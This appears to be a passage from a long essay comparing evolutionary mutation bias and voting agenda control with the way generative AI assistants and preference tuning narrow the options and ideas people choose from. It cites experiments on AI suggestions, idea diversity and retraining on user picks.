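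*Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions* (Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues, 2022) then looked at all six types of single-letter change in three species. It estimated β at 1.05 in yeast, 0.98 in *E. coli* and 0.85 in the tuberculosis bacterium. The yeast and *E. coli* data probably include some hitchhikers, mutations that spread only because they sat alongside a useful one. These would exaggerate the influence of mutation. The tuberculosis data consist almost entirely of confirmed resistance mutations, but they give the least precise estimate, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 1.37, though an influence of zero is still unlikely.

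### What the sceptics dispute

Sceptics accept that some mutations are more common than others, but argue that this steers adaptation only under narrow conditions, such as small populations, weak selection or unusually high mutation rates. Cano, Couce and colleagues, in *Misrepresenting biases in arrival*, reply that the theory requires none of these, which Stoltzfus's simulations support. They also object to describing the effect as mutation overpowering selection, because selection can only sort the variants that mutation has already produced.

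The sceptics have a stronger case about existing variation. Many populations already carry plenty of genetic differences, and selection can act on those without waiting for new mutations. Stoltzfus and McCandlish included only changes that had evidently arisen as new mutations, so their data show that mutation bias matters when adaptation depends on new mutations, but not how often adaptation depends on them. Supporters of the theory answer that mutation also helped to produce the existing variation, which is true but doesn't answer that question.

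### Guided variation in culture

In culture, the supply of variants can also affect evolution through what Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson call guided variation. People learn something from others, alter it through their own experience and pass on the altered version. Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), a founding work in the study of cultural evolution, distinguishes this from biased transmission, the cultural form of selection, in which people choose which existing versions to copy.

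Suppose a share p of people sing one song and everyone else sings a rival. In the simplest model, if people prefer the first song with strength b, biased transmission changes its share by about b × p × (1 − p) each generation. When everyone sings the same song, p is 0 or 1 and the change is zero, because nobody has another song to choose.

Guided variation doesn't require anyone to choose between options. When people alter what they learn, they drift towards some value H of a trait, such as how complicated songs are. If the average value of the trait is x, the average moves by g × (H − x), where g is the strength of the drift. This happens even when everyone starts with the same song.

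Selection and biased mutation can operate at once. In an experiment by Eriksson and Coultas that Nettle describes, participants favoured disgusting content both in choosing which stories to read and in how they changed the stories when retelling them. Nettle also thinks the classic models are too simple, because they include only changes made in one person's head, when people often reshape an idea together by arguing about it.

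A generative model can affect culture through both routes. When someone asks it for a new song with few instructions, it can act like biased mutation, because the kinds of song it produces most often get the most chances to spread. When someone asks it for variations on an existing song, it can act like guided variation, by moving each version towards the styles most common in its output. People who alter a song tend to move it towards something they can remember, sing or use, while a model's changes depend on its training data and the ratings used to tune it. These directions probably overlap, since people made most of the data, but they need not be the same.

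In the earlier case of listeners who favour strange songs, suppose each song has a strangeness score from 0 to 10 and the model's house style scores 3. In each round, the listeners' picks raise the average by half a point, and the model's variations on the winners then move it a quarter of the way back to 3. If the average starts at 4.5, the picks raise it to 5, and the variations close a quarter of the two-point gap, returning it to 4.5. It stays there for as long as people keep choosing. If it starts at 8, it gradually falls to 4.5.

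The listeners' choices matter, because without them the music's average would fall to 3. If the pull were a tenth instead of a quarter, the average would settle at 7.5, so the result depends a good deal on how strongly real models pull.

A persistent bias may also use up the good options it tends to produce. In *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) engineered *E. coli* strains whose mutations ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions, compared with about 54% transitions in the normal strain. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* reports that strains with more of the usual bias had up to ten times fewer beneficial mutations left, while strains with the opposite bias could reach a wider range of them. If something similar happens in culture, styles in which generators have already made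 millions of songs will have fewer good songs left to find, and the best new material will more often be in styles they rarely produce.

Defenders of the selection argument can reply that listeners, unlike bacteria, can request the variation they want. A listener can ask a generator for free jazz, and a company that notices unmet demand can supply more of it. This weakens the comparison with genes if the generator can make good free jazz and the company reads the demand correctly. In the example of the 1,100 songs, A had five hits for every B hit, but each B song was twice as likely to become a hit. A company that compares total hits will make more A songs, but it would switch to B if it compared hits per song released.

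## Control of the agenda in a flying club's vote

An agenda setter decides which options people choose from and in what order. A company that decides which kinds of song a service offers is an agenda setter. Political scientists have studied how much power agenda setters have in committees and elections where everyone votes freely and the majority wins.

Charles Plott, an economist, and Michael Levine, a lawyer, tried out agenda control on their own flying club in the 1970s. The club would meet once to decide by majority vote which aircraft its members could fly. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about the rest. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda, so they designed one to produce the fleet they wanted.

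Their agenda was a series of questions about the fleet, each of which eliminated some of the remaining possibilities. To predict the votes, they assumed that a member choosing between two groups of fleets would follow one of three rules. Some would vote for the group containing their favourite, some against the group containing their least favourite, and the rest for the group they liked better on average.

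Suppose a member scores the fleets in one group 10, 1 and 1, and those in the other group 6, 6 and 6. Under the first rule she votes for the group with the 10, but under either of the other two rules she votes against that group, and so against her favourite fleet. A designer who wants to get rid of a popular fleet can therefore group it with unpopular ones.

The club chose the fleet that Plott and Levine had aimed for. But a single meeting isn't enough evidence that the agenda was responsible, since members might have chosen that fleet anyway. Plott and Levine then set up committees in a laboratory and paid participants according to which option their committee chose, so that they could give different committees the same preferences and change only the agenda. Different agendas led to different decisions, and they concluded that an agenda can influence a committee within a range of circumstances.

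### Three voters and three planes

A smaller example shows why the order of votes can matter so much. Suppose a club has three members and can afford one plane.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | two-seater | four-seater | six-seater |
| Ben | four-seater | six-seater | two-seater |
| Cara | six-seater | two-seater | four-seater |

Ann and Cara prefer the two-seater to the four-seater. Ann and Ben prefer the four-seater to the six-seater, and Ben and Cara prefer the six-seater to the two-seater. Every plane loses to one of the others, so the club as a whole has no favourite.

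If the club votes on two planes and then puts the winner against the third, the plane held back for the second vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three without changing anyone's mind. If the two-seater meets the four-seater first, it wins and then loses to the six-seater. If the four-seater meets the six-seater first, it wins and then loses to the two-seater.

Ann could resist by thinking ahead. When the six-seater is held back for the second vote, she can see that it will beat the two-seater, and it is the plane she likes least. If she votes for the four-seater in the first vote instead, it wins both. But an agenda setter who wants the six-seater and expects members to think ahead like this can hold back the two-seater. Ben then sees that the four-seater, his favorite, would lose the second vote, so he votes for the six-seater in the first, and it wins both.

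*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) describes theories in which strategic voting of this kind greatly reduces an agenda setter's power. But it argues that these theories cover only one type of agenda, and that the setter's influence grows again when they include every type legislatures commonly use.

The best-known general result is in McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). Suppose options differ in at least two ways, such as fleet size and cost, and no option beats all the others in majority votes. If people vote for whichever of two options they prefer, someone who knows their preferences and controls the agenda can lead the group from any option to any other through a series of majority votes. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) showed that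 this holds under fairly weak assumptions about preferences. The final option can even be one that every voter likes less than some alternative.

The theorem shows that such a path exists, but it may be long and strange. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller found that moving a group toward the centre of its members' preferences is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably end near that centre.

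These results are about groups, and most cultural choices are individual. If a listener ranks songs consistently, the order in which she compares them doesn't affect which one she picks, as long as her favourite is among them. An agenda setter therefore has to influence her by deciding which songs she can compare and what happens if she refuses them all.

### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a setter who can make a single offer. In their typical case, a school superintendent who wants as much money as possible proposes a budget to local voters. If voters reject it, the district gets its fallback, which is what a chooser is left with after declining every offer. The law sets this fallback.

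Suppose there is one voter, her ideal budget is 50, and she dislikes a budget more the further it is from 50 in either direction. With a fallback of 20, she is 30 below her ideal if she refuses. She will therefore accept anything up to 30 above it, and the superintendent can get 80. With a fallback of 45, she will accept only up to 55. For any fallback below her ideal, the rule is:

**highest budget she will accept = 2 × her ideal − the fallback**

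If the fallback is 50 or more, the superintendent can't get any increase. The voter's preferences and right to refuse are the same in each case, yet the result ranges from 55 to 80 depending on what happens if she says no.

Her approval is also poor evidence of how well the choice served her. She is exactly as well off at 80 as she would have been at 20, so the superintendent got all the benefit of the proposal.

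With many voters, the setter needs the support of half of them, and Romer and Rosenthal show that the decisive voter isn't always the one in the middle. In their example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one. If it is bad enough, they will approve a sum that all of them consider too high.

Romer and Rosenthal call the result "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". A large majority of voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without their approval. When every dollar needs approval, refusing means having no schools at all, and the setter can use that threat to get a very large budget. So adding a right of approval can leave people worse off if it also removes the fallback. Someone who requires a human to approve every AI output should ask what alternative that person has after refusing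 one.

### Oregon's school budgets

School budget votes in Oregon came close to being the experiment. Districts needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit, which was based on a figure related to their spending in 1916, raised by 6% a year. If voters refused, some districts could still spend a decent amount and others almost nothing, for reasons that had little to do with what voters or superintendents wanted at the time.

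Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed votes on the 1971–72 budgets in 111 of these districts. They estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts with fallbacks just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3% higher than those just above it. The threat of closure was real, since schools in some districts closed for several months after failed votes. The threshold is estimated from the same data, with a margin of error of roughly $75, so the 14.3% is less precise than it looks.

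The voters also seemed to misjudge their fallback. Districts received an average of $229 per student in state aid whether or not a budget passed, but people voted as if that money didn't exist. If they had counted it, nearly all the districts would have been above the threshold. A chooser's power therefore depends on the fallback she believes she has.

Rejecting a budget didn't change the next offer much, either. Of the 42 districts where the first proposal failed, 16 put the same budget to a second vote, three raised it slightly, and only ten cut it by more than 2%. Even so, 25 of the 42 second votes passed. Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign that superintendents learned from rejection, though with so few repeat votes they could have missed a modest effect.

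Better evidence comes from a later change in the law. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon gave districts a "safety net" that guaranteed at least the previous year's budget in dollars if a vote failed. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited setters' ability to use the fallback as a threat. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* studies the years just before the change and reports that large districts used low fallbacks and implied school closures to get more money than voters wanted to spend.

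Not all agenda setters use their full power. In a study of 544 school districts in New York, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that proposals in large districts were closer to what the superintendent in the model would propose, while those in small districts were closer to what the middle voter wanted.

A good fallback may also fail to protect a group if the setter can keep making offers. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a series of votes in which each proposal that passes becomes the fallback for the next. The setter always ends up with her favourite outcome, whatever the initial fallback, even when voters think ahead. This depends on having several voters, so that one majority can approve what another would have refused. A single person with consistent tastes who accepts only improvements can't end up worse off than she started.

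### Options that never reach the table

All these cases involve a proposal to vote on. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power by winning decisions, but also by shaping values and institutions so that only issues harmless to them come up for discussion. A superintendent who makes sure nobody proposes merging two districts has exercised power, even though no vote takes place.

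Control of the agenda is hard to prove. Many options never come up because nobody wants them, and their absence looks the same as that of options someone kept off the agenda. A researcher would need to know what people would have chosen if the option had been available. This is easier to find out with AI systems than with town councils, because researchers can give the same task to people with and without an assistant's suggestions and compare the results.

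### What AI suggestions do to choices

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States. Participants wrote short pieces on topics from their own culture, such as a favourite food or festival, with or without autocomplete suggestions from a standard commercial model. With suggestions, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans'. The Indians kept about 25% of the suggestions they saw, and the Americans about 19%.

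An Indian participant who wanted to write about the film star Shah Rukh Khan might type an S and see Shaquille O'Neal or Scarlett Johansson. Anyone set on writing about Khan could easily ignore the suggestion. It probably matters more to someone who hasn't yet decided which actor to write about, because it helps determine which names she considers. Nobody designed the assistant to favour American culture, so this is close to the biased variation described in the previous section, except that it reaches people before they have a variant of their own.

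Suggestions can also change what people say they believe. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 participants, who wrote about issues such as the death penalty. Some had an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their views had moved toward the assistant's position, and most were unaware of its influence. The effect was stronger than when people read similar arguments as static text, and warning participants about the bias didn't reduce it.

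*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the closest test of shortlists. It had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive from a large catalogue, in which the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a conventional search engine gave those books better placement, 22% of people picked one, hardly more than chance. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61% did. Most people didn't notice the steering, and a "sponsored" label made no significant difference.

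The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no better on average than the rest. The gap of 39 percentage points between the two groups must therefore come largely from how the books were presented. Everyone picked their own book, but the picks mostly reflected what the chatbot was promoting.

In the last two experiments, researchers deliberately biased the assistants, so the results show how much influence an agenda setter could have. Ordinary assistants may have less. All the experiments used brief, low-stakes tasks. A person choosing a novel to spend two weeks with might look further, and someone disappointed by several recommendations might stop trusting the assistant.

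An assistant can also narrow the options the way Plott and Levine did. Suppose someone asks for a film and the assistant asks whether she wants a comedy or a drama. The film she would like most is a comedy, but she dislikes most comedies, so she says drama. The assistant offers five good dramas, and she picks one and enjoys it. No one could tell from her choice that a different first question would have led to a film she liked more.

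### Rival assistants

One reply, which is correct in the model, is that an agenda setter's power depends on having no competition. Suppose the chooser's ideal is 50, her fallback is 20, and one assistant offers her 80. A second assistant that is also trying to get as much as possible can offer 79, and she will take that. The first can respond with 78, and the contest continues until someone offers 50, even if neither assistant cares about her.

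Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the role of setter would produce the result the middle voter wants, or whether some of the monopoly power would survive. They also pointed out that organising can be costly for people who want less spending.

Competition between AI assistants could fall short for two reasons. First, rivals may have similar limits. If two assistants learned from much the same data and neither can produce anything below 70, competition can't bring their offers below 70, and adding a third assistant with the same limits doesn't help. Second, people have to compare the offers. Salvi and colleagues' participants mostly didn't notice that the chatbot was promoting certain books, so they had little reason to consult another one. Like the Oregon voters who overlooked state aid, they may have acted as if they had no better alternative when they did.

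Competition therefore helps most when the rivals differ and are easy to compare. A reader who asks an assistant, a librarian and a friend for a novel is in a stronger position than one who asks three assistants. Competition also helps when rivals have opposite biases, because someone whose ideal is 50 can use an assistant that pushes upward to counter one that pushes downward.

### Asking for anything

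The other reply is that a person who can prompt for any option no longer has to choose from a menu. Oregon's voters could only vote yes or no on a budget, while someone using an AI generator can describe the song she wants and in that sense set her own agenda.

This would settle the matter if asking took no effort and the generator did exactly what she asked. Otherwise, being able to ask gives her a better fallback. Suppose her ideal is still 50, and working out a good prompt is as unpleasant to her as getting a result 10 away from it. She will then accept any ready-made suggestion up to 60 rather than write a prompt. If the generator also gives her 58 when she asks for 50, prompting is as bad for her as a result 18 away from her ideal, so she will accept a suggestion as high as 68.

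That is much better for her than the 80 she would have accepted with a fallback of 20, so open prompting does limit the setter's power. How much depends on the effort prompting takes and on how closely the result matches the request, both of which can be measured. Better generators should produce closer matches, but they may reduce the effort less, because part of it is deciding what to want.

The arithmetic also assumes that she knows her ideal, and the experiments give reasons to doubt that. Participants in all three studies could type whatever they liked. Writers could ignore every suggestion, and people choosing a book could ask the chatbot about any title or subject in the catalogue, but their choices still shifted. Suggestions that only saved effort should have changed what people wrote but not what they believed, yet Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that people's views shifted too.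 In the model's terms, the assistant had moved the chooser's ideal, and improving her fallback cannot correct for that.

People who arrive with a definite idea should be much harder to steer than people who start without one. An experiment could test this by asking some participants to write down what they want before an assistant suggests anything, then comparing their final choices with those of participants who see the suggestions first. If the two groups choose similarly, prompting protects people well, and if they don't, the order matters even for someone choosing alone.

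For now, most people also have a strong fallback that doesn't depend on prompting, because nearly all the music and literature that existed before generative AI is still available. Romer and Rosenthal's highway department had to destroy the old bridge to build a new one, whereas generating a song leaves older recordings intact. A listener who dislikes what an assistant offers can go back to those recordings if she remembers that they exist and can find them. However, readers who want a novel about the present or a report on last night's council meeting can refuse the AI version only if somebody is still being paid to write another.

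## The range of ideas a preference-tuned model offers

A person who asks an AI assistant for ideas can only choose from the ideas it produces, so their variety limits her choice. Brainstorming experiments are a good way to measure that variety because researchers can give many people the same task and compare all the ideas they submit.

The toy experiment, in which ChatGPT users kept turning a brick and a fan into much the same toy, was originally a test of individual creativity. Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung randomly assigned people to do creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. Each person submitted one idea, and outside judges rated the ideas from ChatGPT users as more original and useful. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) used the same data in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* to measure how much the ideas differed from one another.

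Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity* reports that, across all the tasks, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. One experiment showed no clear drop, and the researchers suspect its task was so narrow that even unaided people had little room to differ. Lee and Chung's participants used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still much less varied than people's.

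The participants were partly responsible, since many typed similar prompts. They were free to vary them but mostly didn't, though Terwiesch thinks it would be "foolish" not to when it takes so little effort.

Two studies from 2024 had already found this split between the person and the group. In Doshi and Hauser's study, writers produced more creative stories with an AI assistant, but the stories resembled one another more. Anderson and colleagues found that ChatGPT narrowed a group's ideas but not each person's. This narrowing is hard to fix by choosing, because someone looking over her own list sees a normal amount of variety.

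### Repetition in newer models

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short Franz Kafka story in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. None of GPT-4's 100 endings resembles Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and in 16 there is a bakery on the way.

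To measure this, the researchers cut stories into short segments and had a model write 20 alternative continuations from each earlier point in the story. GPT-4 then checked how many of these contained the same plot event. An event found in a fraction p of the continuations scores −log p, so one found in half of them scores about 0.7 and one found in a single continuation out of 20 scores about 3. A segment's final score is an average that gives more weight to continuations branching off early. Human stories scored more than 6 points above stories by LLaMA-3, an open model from Meta. When the researchers compared LLaMA-3's stories with GPT-4's continuations instead of its own, the scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, so a second model would have added little that was new.

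Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested many more models. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended questions of the kind people really ask chatbots. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts with nearly the same list have a similarity close to 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. The similarity between different models' answers averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

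The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Nearly all the answers seemed to fall into two groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue that these figures prove less than they appear to. The original comparison was with answers to unrelated questions, which score about 0.1 because they share no subject, though Jiang and colleagues call this only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Same-question pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the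 headline figure suggests.

They also sorted the time metaphors by what each compares time to. The river appears in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of the original study's answers from 43 models. The weaver appears in only 3.3% of the original study's answers, and the rest are scattered over many rare comparisons. So the models do concentrate heavily on one idea, but the two-group description is wrong. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

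It is harder to say whether the models are at fault for the river metaphor's dominance, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Neither team collected a usable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) found that GPT-4o offered a narrower range of ideas than people did. In the study, 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions each listed ten ideas for fitness products. The researchers sorted each idea by its area of fitness, the psychological need it meets and the form of the product. Of the 810 possible combinations, the people covered 208 and GPT-4o covered 89. The researchers did not use embeddings to compare ideas because embeddings respond to wording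 as well as meaning. Two people's advice to eat fruit had an embedding similarity of only 0.37, while a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope from a model scored 0.71.

Nearly all of that gap was there from the first idea. In groups of ten, people's first ideas covered 14.3 of the 28 categories on average, and GPT-4o's covered 8.7. After that, people and GPT-4o branched out at the same rate, adding about one new category per idea. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much newer OpenAI model, but its first ideas covered only 4.2 categories. Ten identical ideas would cover three, since every idea has an area, a need and a form, so ten fresh sessions with the newer model began with very similar ideas. This is only one task, and fitness gadgets may suit such a comparison unusually well, but the result is evidence against the hope that better models will fix the problem by themselves.

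### How tuning turns a mild preference into a uniform answer

Most chatbots are preference-tuned models. After learning from a large body of text, they are trained further to produce what people rate highly.

1. Start with a model that already follows instructions. Call the probability that it produces a particular output p(x).
2. Show people pairs of outputs and record which one they prefer.
3. Fit a score r to every output so that the scores predict the choices. In the usual formula, the chance that someone prefers x to y is exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))].
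4. Adjust the model to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving away from where it started. The number β sets the size of the penalty.

The best possible solution to step 4 has a simple form:

**new probability of x ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)**

The symbol ∝ means that the results need rescaling to add up to 1. As in the odds formula for mutation, an option's original frequency is multiplied by how much people favour it. Unlike in that formula, β controls how much the preference counts, and a small β magnifies it.

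Suppose a model writes two kinds of love song, A and B, equally often, and 60% of people prefer A. A then scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, higher than B. The last column of the table gives the chance that a listener who asks for four songs gets at least one B.

| β | Factor by which A's odds rise | Share of A songs | Chance of a B among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 77% |
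| 0.25 | 5.1 | 84% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 7% |

With β at 1, the model's output matches the split in people's tastes. With β at 0.1, people's tastes are the same, and four listeners in ten prefer B, but the model will rarely offer it to them.

Uniform output is the best policy when each person gets one answer, so it isn't a mistake in the method. If 60% of people like only song A, 40% like only song B, and a program can't tell who likes which, always playing A pleases 60% of them. Playing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time pleases only 52%. Offering each person both songs would please everybody, but scoring outputs one at a time can't reward variety, which is a property of the whole menu.

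Tastes do differ this much in practice. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 judgements of model answers, with 25 people judging each item, and found that people often split over which of two answers was better. On those items, the scores of tuned reward models, the programs that perform step 3, matched the average human rating less well. Some of that drop is probably statistical, since any score will correlate less with ratings when the items are all about equally good. But the drop also suggests the scores are least reliable where people disagree, which is where variety matters most.

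Researchers have not settled how much of the repetition comes from tuning. Jiang and colleagues list shared training data, tuning and contamination from other models' output as possible causes, but don't claim to separate them. Deng and colleagues think the repetition starts before tuning, because a model learns everyone's writing as one pool and draws from it afresh each time, while a birdwatcher or a software engineer knows a small, peculiar part of what people know. On their account, tuning then narrows the draws further. That would fit the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, though one model's score can't establish the cause. None of these experiments measured β for a commercial model, so the table shows what tuning can do, not how far any company has taken it.

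### What widens the range

The easiest remedy is to word the request differently. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, across 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective one, which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, made answers sound much more varied but made their ideas at most a little more varied. A measure of how many independent directions the answers spread in rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. However, the number of distinct ideas, weighted by how common each one was, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled.

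Deng and colleagues got a larger gain by giving each session a different persona. When the personas were famous fitness entrepreneurs, the sessions covered 164 combinations of need, area and form. GPT-4o covered 208, the same as the human group, when they drew personas at random from a large public collection. One of these was a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The politician presumably knows nothing special about fitness, but the persona helps because it gives the session a different starting point from the others.

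Personas also made each session stick more closely to its opening theme. The researchers countered this by having the model write short titles, revise them so that they differed, and then expand them into full ideas. Combining this method with ordinary personas produced more variety than the people did. With GPT-5.6 Sol, however, ordinary personas had a smaller advantage over famous ones, partly because their first ideas were less varied than with GPT-4o.

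Another approach is to generate many candidates and keep the unusual ones. Xu and colleagues built one story piece by piece. GPT-4 wrote 100 versions of each piece, and the program kept the one with the highest uniqueness score. This raised the story's score by 5.3 points but took about 2,000 times as many calls to the model. On a finer version of the test, the story still scored 6.4 points below the human story written from the same prompt.

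Meincke recommends trying five models. The evidence for mixing models is weaker than the evidence for using personas. Xu and colleagues' plots recurred across GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, and in Jiang and colleagues' data, answers from different models were nearly as similar as answers from a single model. However, Youngblood and colleagues report that combining models such as GPT and Claude recovered part of the variety lost in the story-rewriting chains. A mixture can only help as far as the models differ, as was true of the rival assistants in the bargaining example.

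Jiang and colleagues would prefer that developers change the training so that models give varied answers without users having to ask. They tested one alternative, a word-sampling method called min-p, which its inventors present as a way to increase variety. With min-p, 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the inventors' own human ratings show no gain in variety from min-p, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. They add that Jiang and colleagues offer no evidence that a change in training would work either. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier attempts to tune models for varied creative writing but report no gains from them.

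Schaeffer and colleagues also note that a company could reword users' requests behind the scenes. That seems right, and it would probably help more people than advice about prompts, since most of the people in the toy experiment didn't vary theirs. But the company would still decide how wide a range of ideas users are offered.

### Retraining on the outputs people picked

Some image generators, such as Midjourney, produce four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of enlarged Midjourney pictures, so anyone who trains a model on it is training on people's picks. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if models are trained this way for many rounds.

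In each round of their model, the generator produces K outputs at random and a person picks one. The chance of picking a given output is exp(r), where r is the output's score, divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K outputs. The next generator learns to reproduce the picks. An output's new share of production is its old share times a factor that increases with its score and can never exceed K. When K is very large, this factor is proportional to exp(r), so each round multiplies every share by exp(r) and rescales the shares to sum to 1.

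Suppose a generator makes three kinds of picture, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The most popular kind starts out as the rarest.

| Round | Score 1 | Score 0.5 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| 2 | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| 3 | 69% | 23% | 9% |
| 4 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 5 | 88% | 11% | 1% |

These scores describe fairly mild preferences. If people had to choose between one picture of the first kind and one of the third, they would pick the third 27% of the time. Yet after five rounds, their choices have almost eliminated the third kind from the options.

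Ferbach and colleagues show that in this limit, t rounds of retraining give the same result as one round of preference tuning with β equal to 1/t, so five rounds match a β of 0.2. The users' picks produce this result without anyone fitting a score, setting a penalty or intending it.

Larger menus narrow the range faster. If people in the example choose between two pictures at a time, the shares after the first round are 26%, 32% and 42%, a much smaller shift. A long menu helps a person find what she likes today, as with the listener who preferred B songs, but it also removes the alternatives faster if the generator learns from her picks.

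The main theorem concerns what happens in the long run. Let r* be the highest score that any of the first generator's outputs can have, and suppose that the first generator has some chance of producing outputs with exactly that score. Write p* for the first generator's distribution with everything below r* removed and the rest rescaled. Then the distribution after t rounds, p_t, satisfies

**D(p* ‖ p_t) → 0 as t → ∞**

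where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In other words, everything except the top-scoring outputs disappears, and the top-scoring ones keep their original proportions to each other.

The proof also assumes that each new generator reproduces the picks perfectly, that the training data contains nothing else, and that the scores stay the same from round to round and apply to everyone. Each round, the average of exp(r) rises by at least (K − 1)/K × variance / exp(r*), where the variance is that of exp(r) among the current outputs. Improvement therefore depends on differences in appeal, and each round removes some of them. In DarwinTunes, copying errors stalled progress before better loops could be reached. Here copying is perfect, so eventually only the outputs people like most remain.

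Earlier research found that quality deteriorates when models train on their own output, a problem known as model collapse. Users would easily notice this. But when people pick among the outputs, average appeal rises in every round, so a company tracking user satisfaction would see only improvement.

The assumption that everyone shares one score matters a lot. Suppose 60% of users prefer A pictures to B pictures by one point and the other 40% prefer B by one point. If each new generator learns from users' picks among many options, its output settles at about 72% A and 28% B. If the company instead averages everyone's scores first, A leads by 0.2 points overall, and B's share heads toward zero. A minority taste can survive the loop if the minority's preference is strong enough. In this example, even when the generator learns from picks, B dies out unless each camp picks its favourite more than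 60% of the time when choosing between one A picture and one B picture. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) covers the general case of people with different tastes.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theorem with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, such as planes and animals. They used an image classifier instead of people to choose among the pictures. In one test the classifier favoured pictures that looked like planes, and over ten rounds the generator came to produce almost nothing else. In a second test the classifier favoured any picture it could identify with confidence, whatever the class. The mix of classes still became uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. So a seemingly neutral preference for clear pictures changed what the pictures showed.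 Real users aren't classifiers, but their preferences could have similar side effects.

### Fresh human work in the mixture

A natural reply is that companies don't have to train only on people's choices among AI outputs. People still make pictures and songs, and their new work keeps entering the training data.

Ferbach and colleagues' results support this. They analysed a generator that starts out matching a fixed body of reference work, then learns from that work and from picks in the ratio 1 to λ. If λ is less than 1/(K − 1), the generator's divergence from the reference work, measured as before, never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). This means picks must make up less than 1/K of the training data, or less than a quarter for a grid of four pictures. Above that limit the bound is no longer guaranteed, though the generator may still be stable. When picks made up a third of the data in the CIFAR-10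 test, the ten classes stayed roughly equal while average scores rose and then levelled off.

In the example with three kinds of picture, suppose human work supplies half of the training data in every round, always in the original proportions of 20, 30 and 50%. The generator's output then settles at roughly 38, 27 and 34%. People get more of what they like, and the least popular kind still makes up about a third of the output. A defender of the selection argument would consider this close to ideal.

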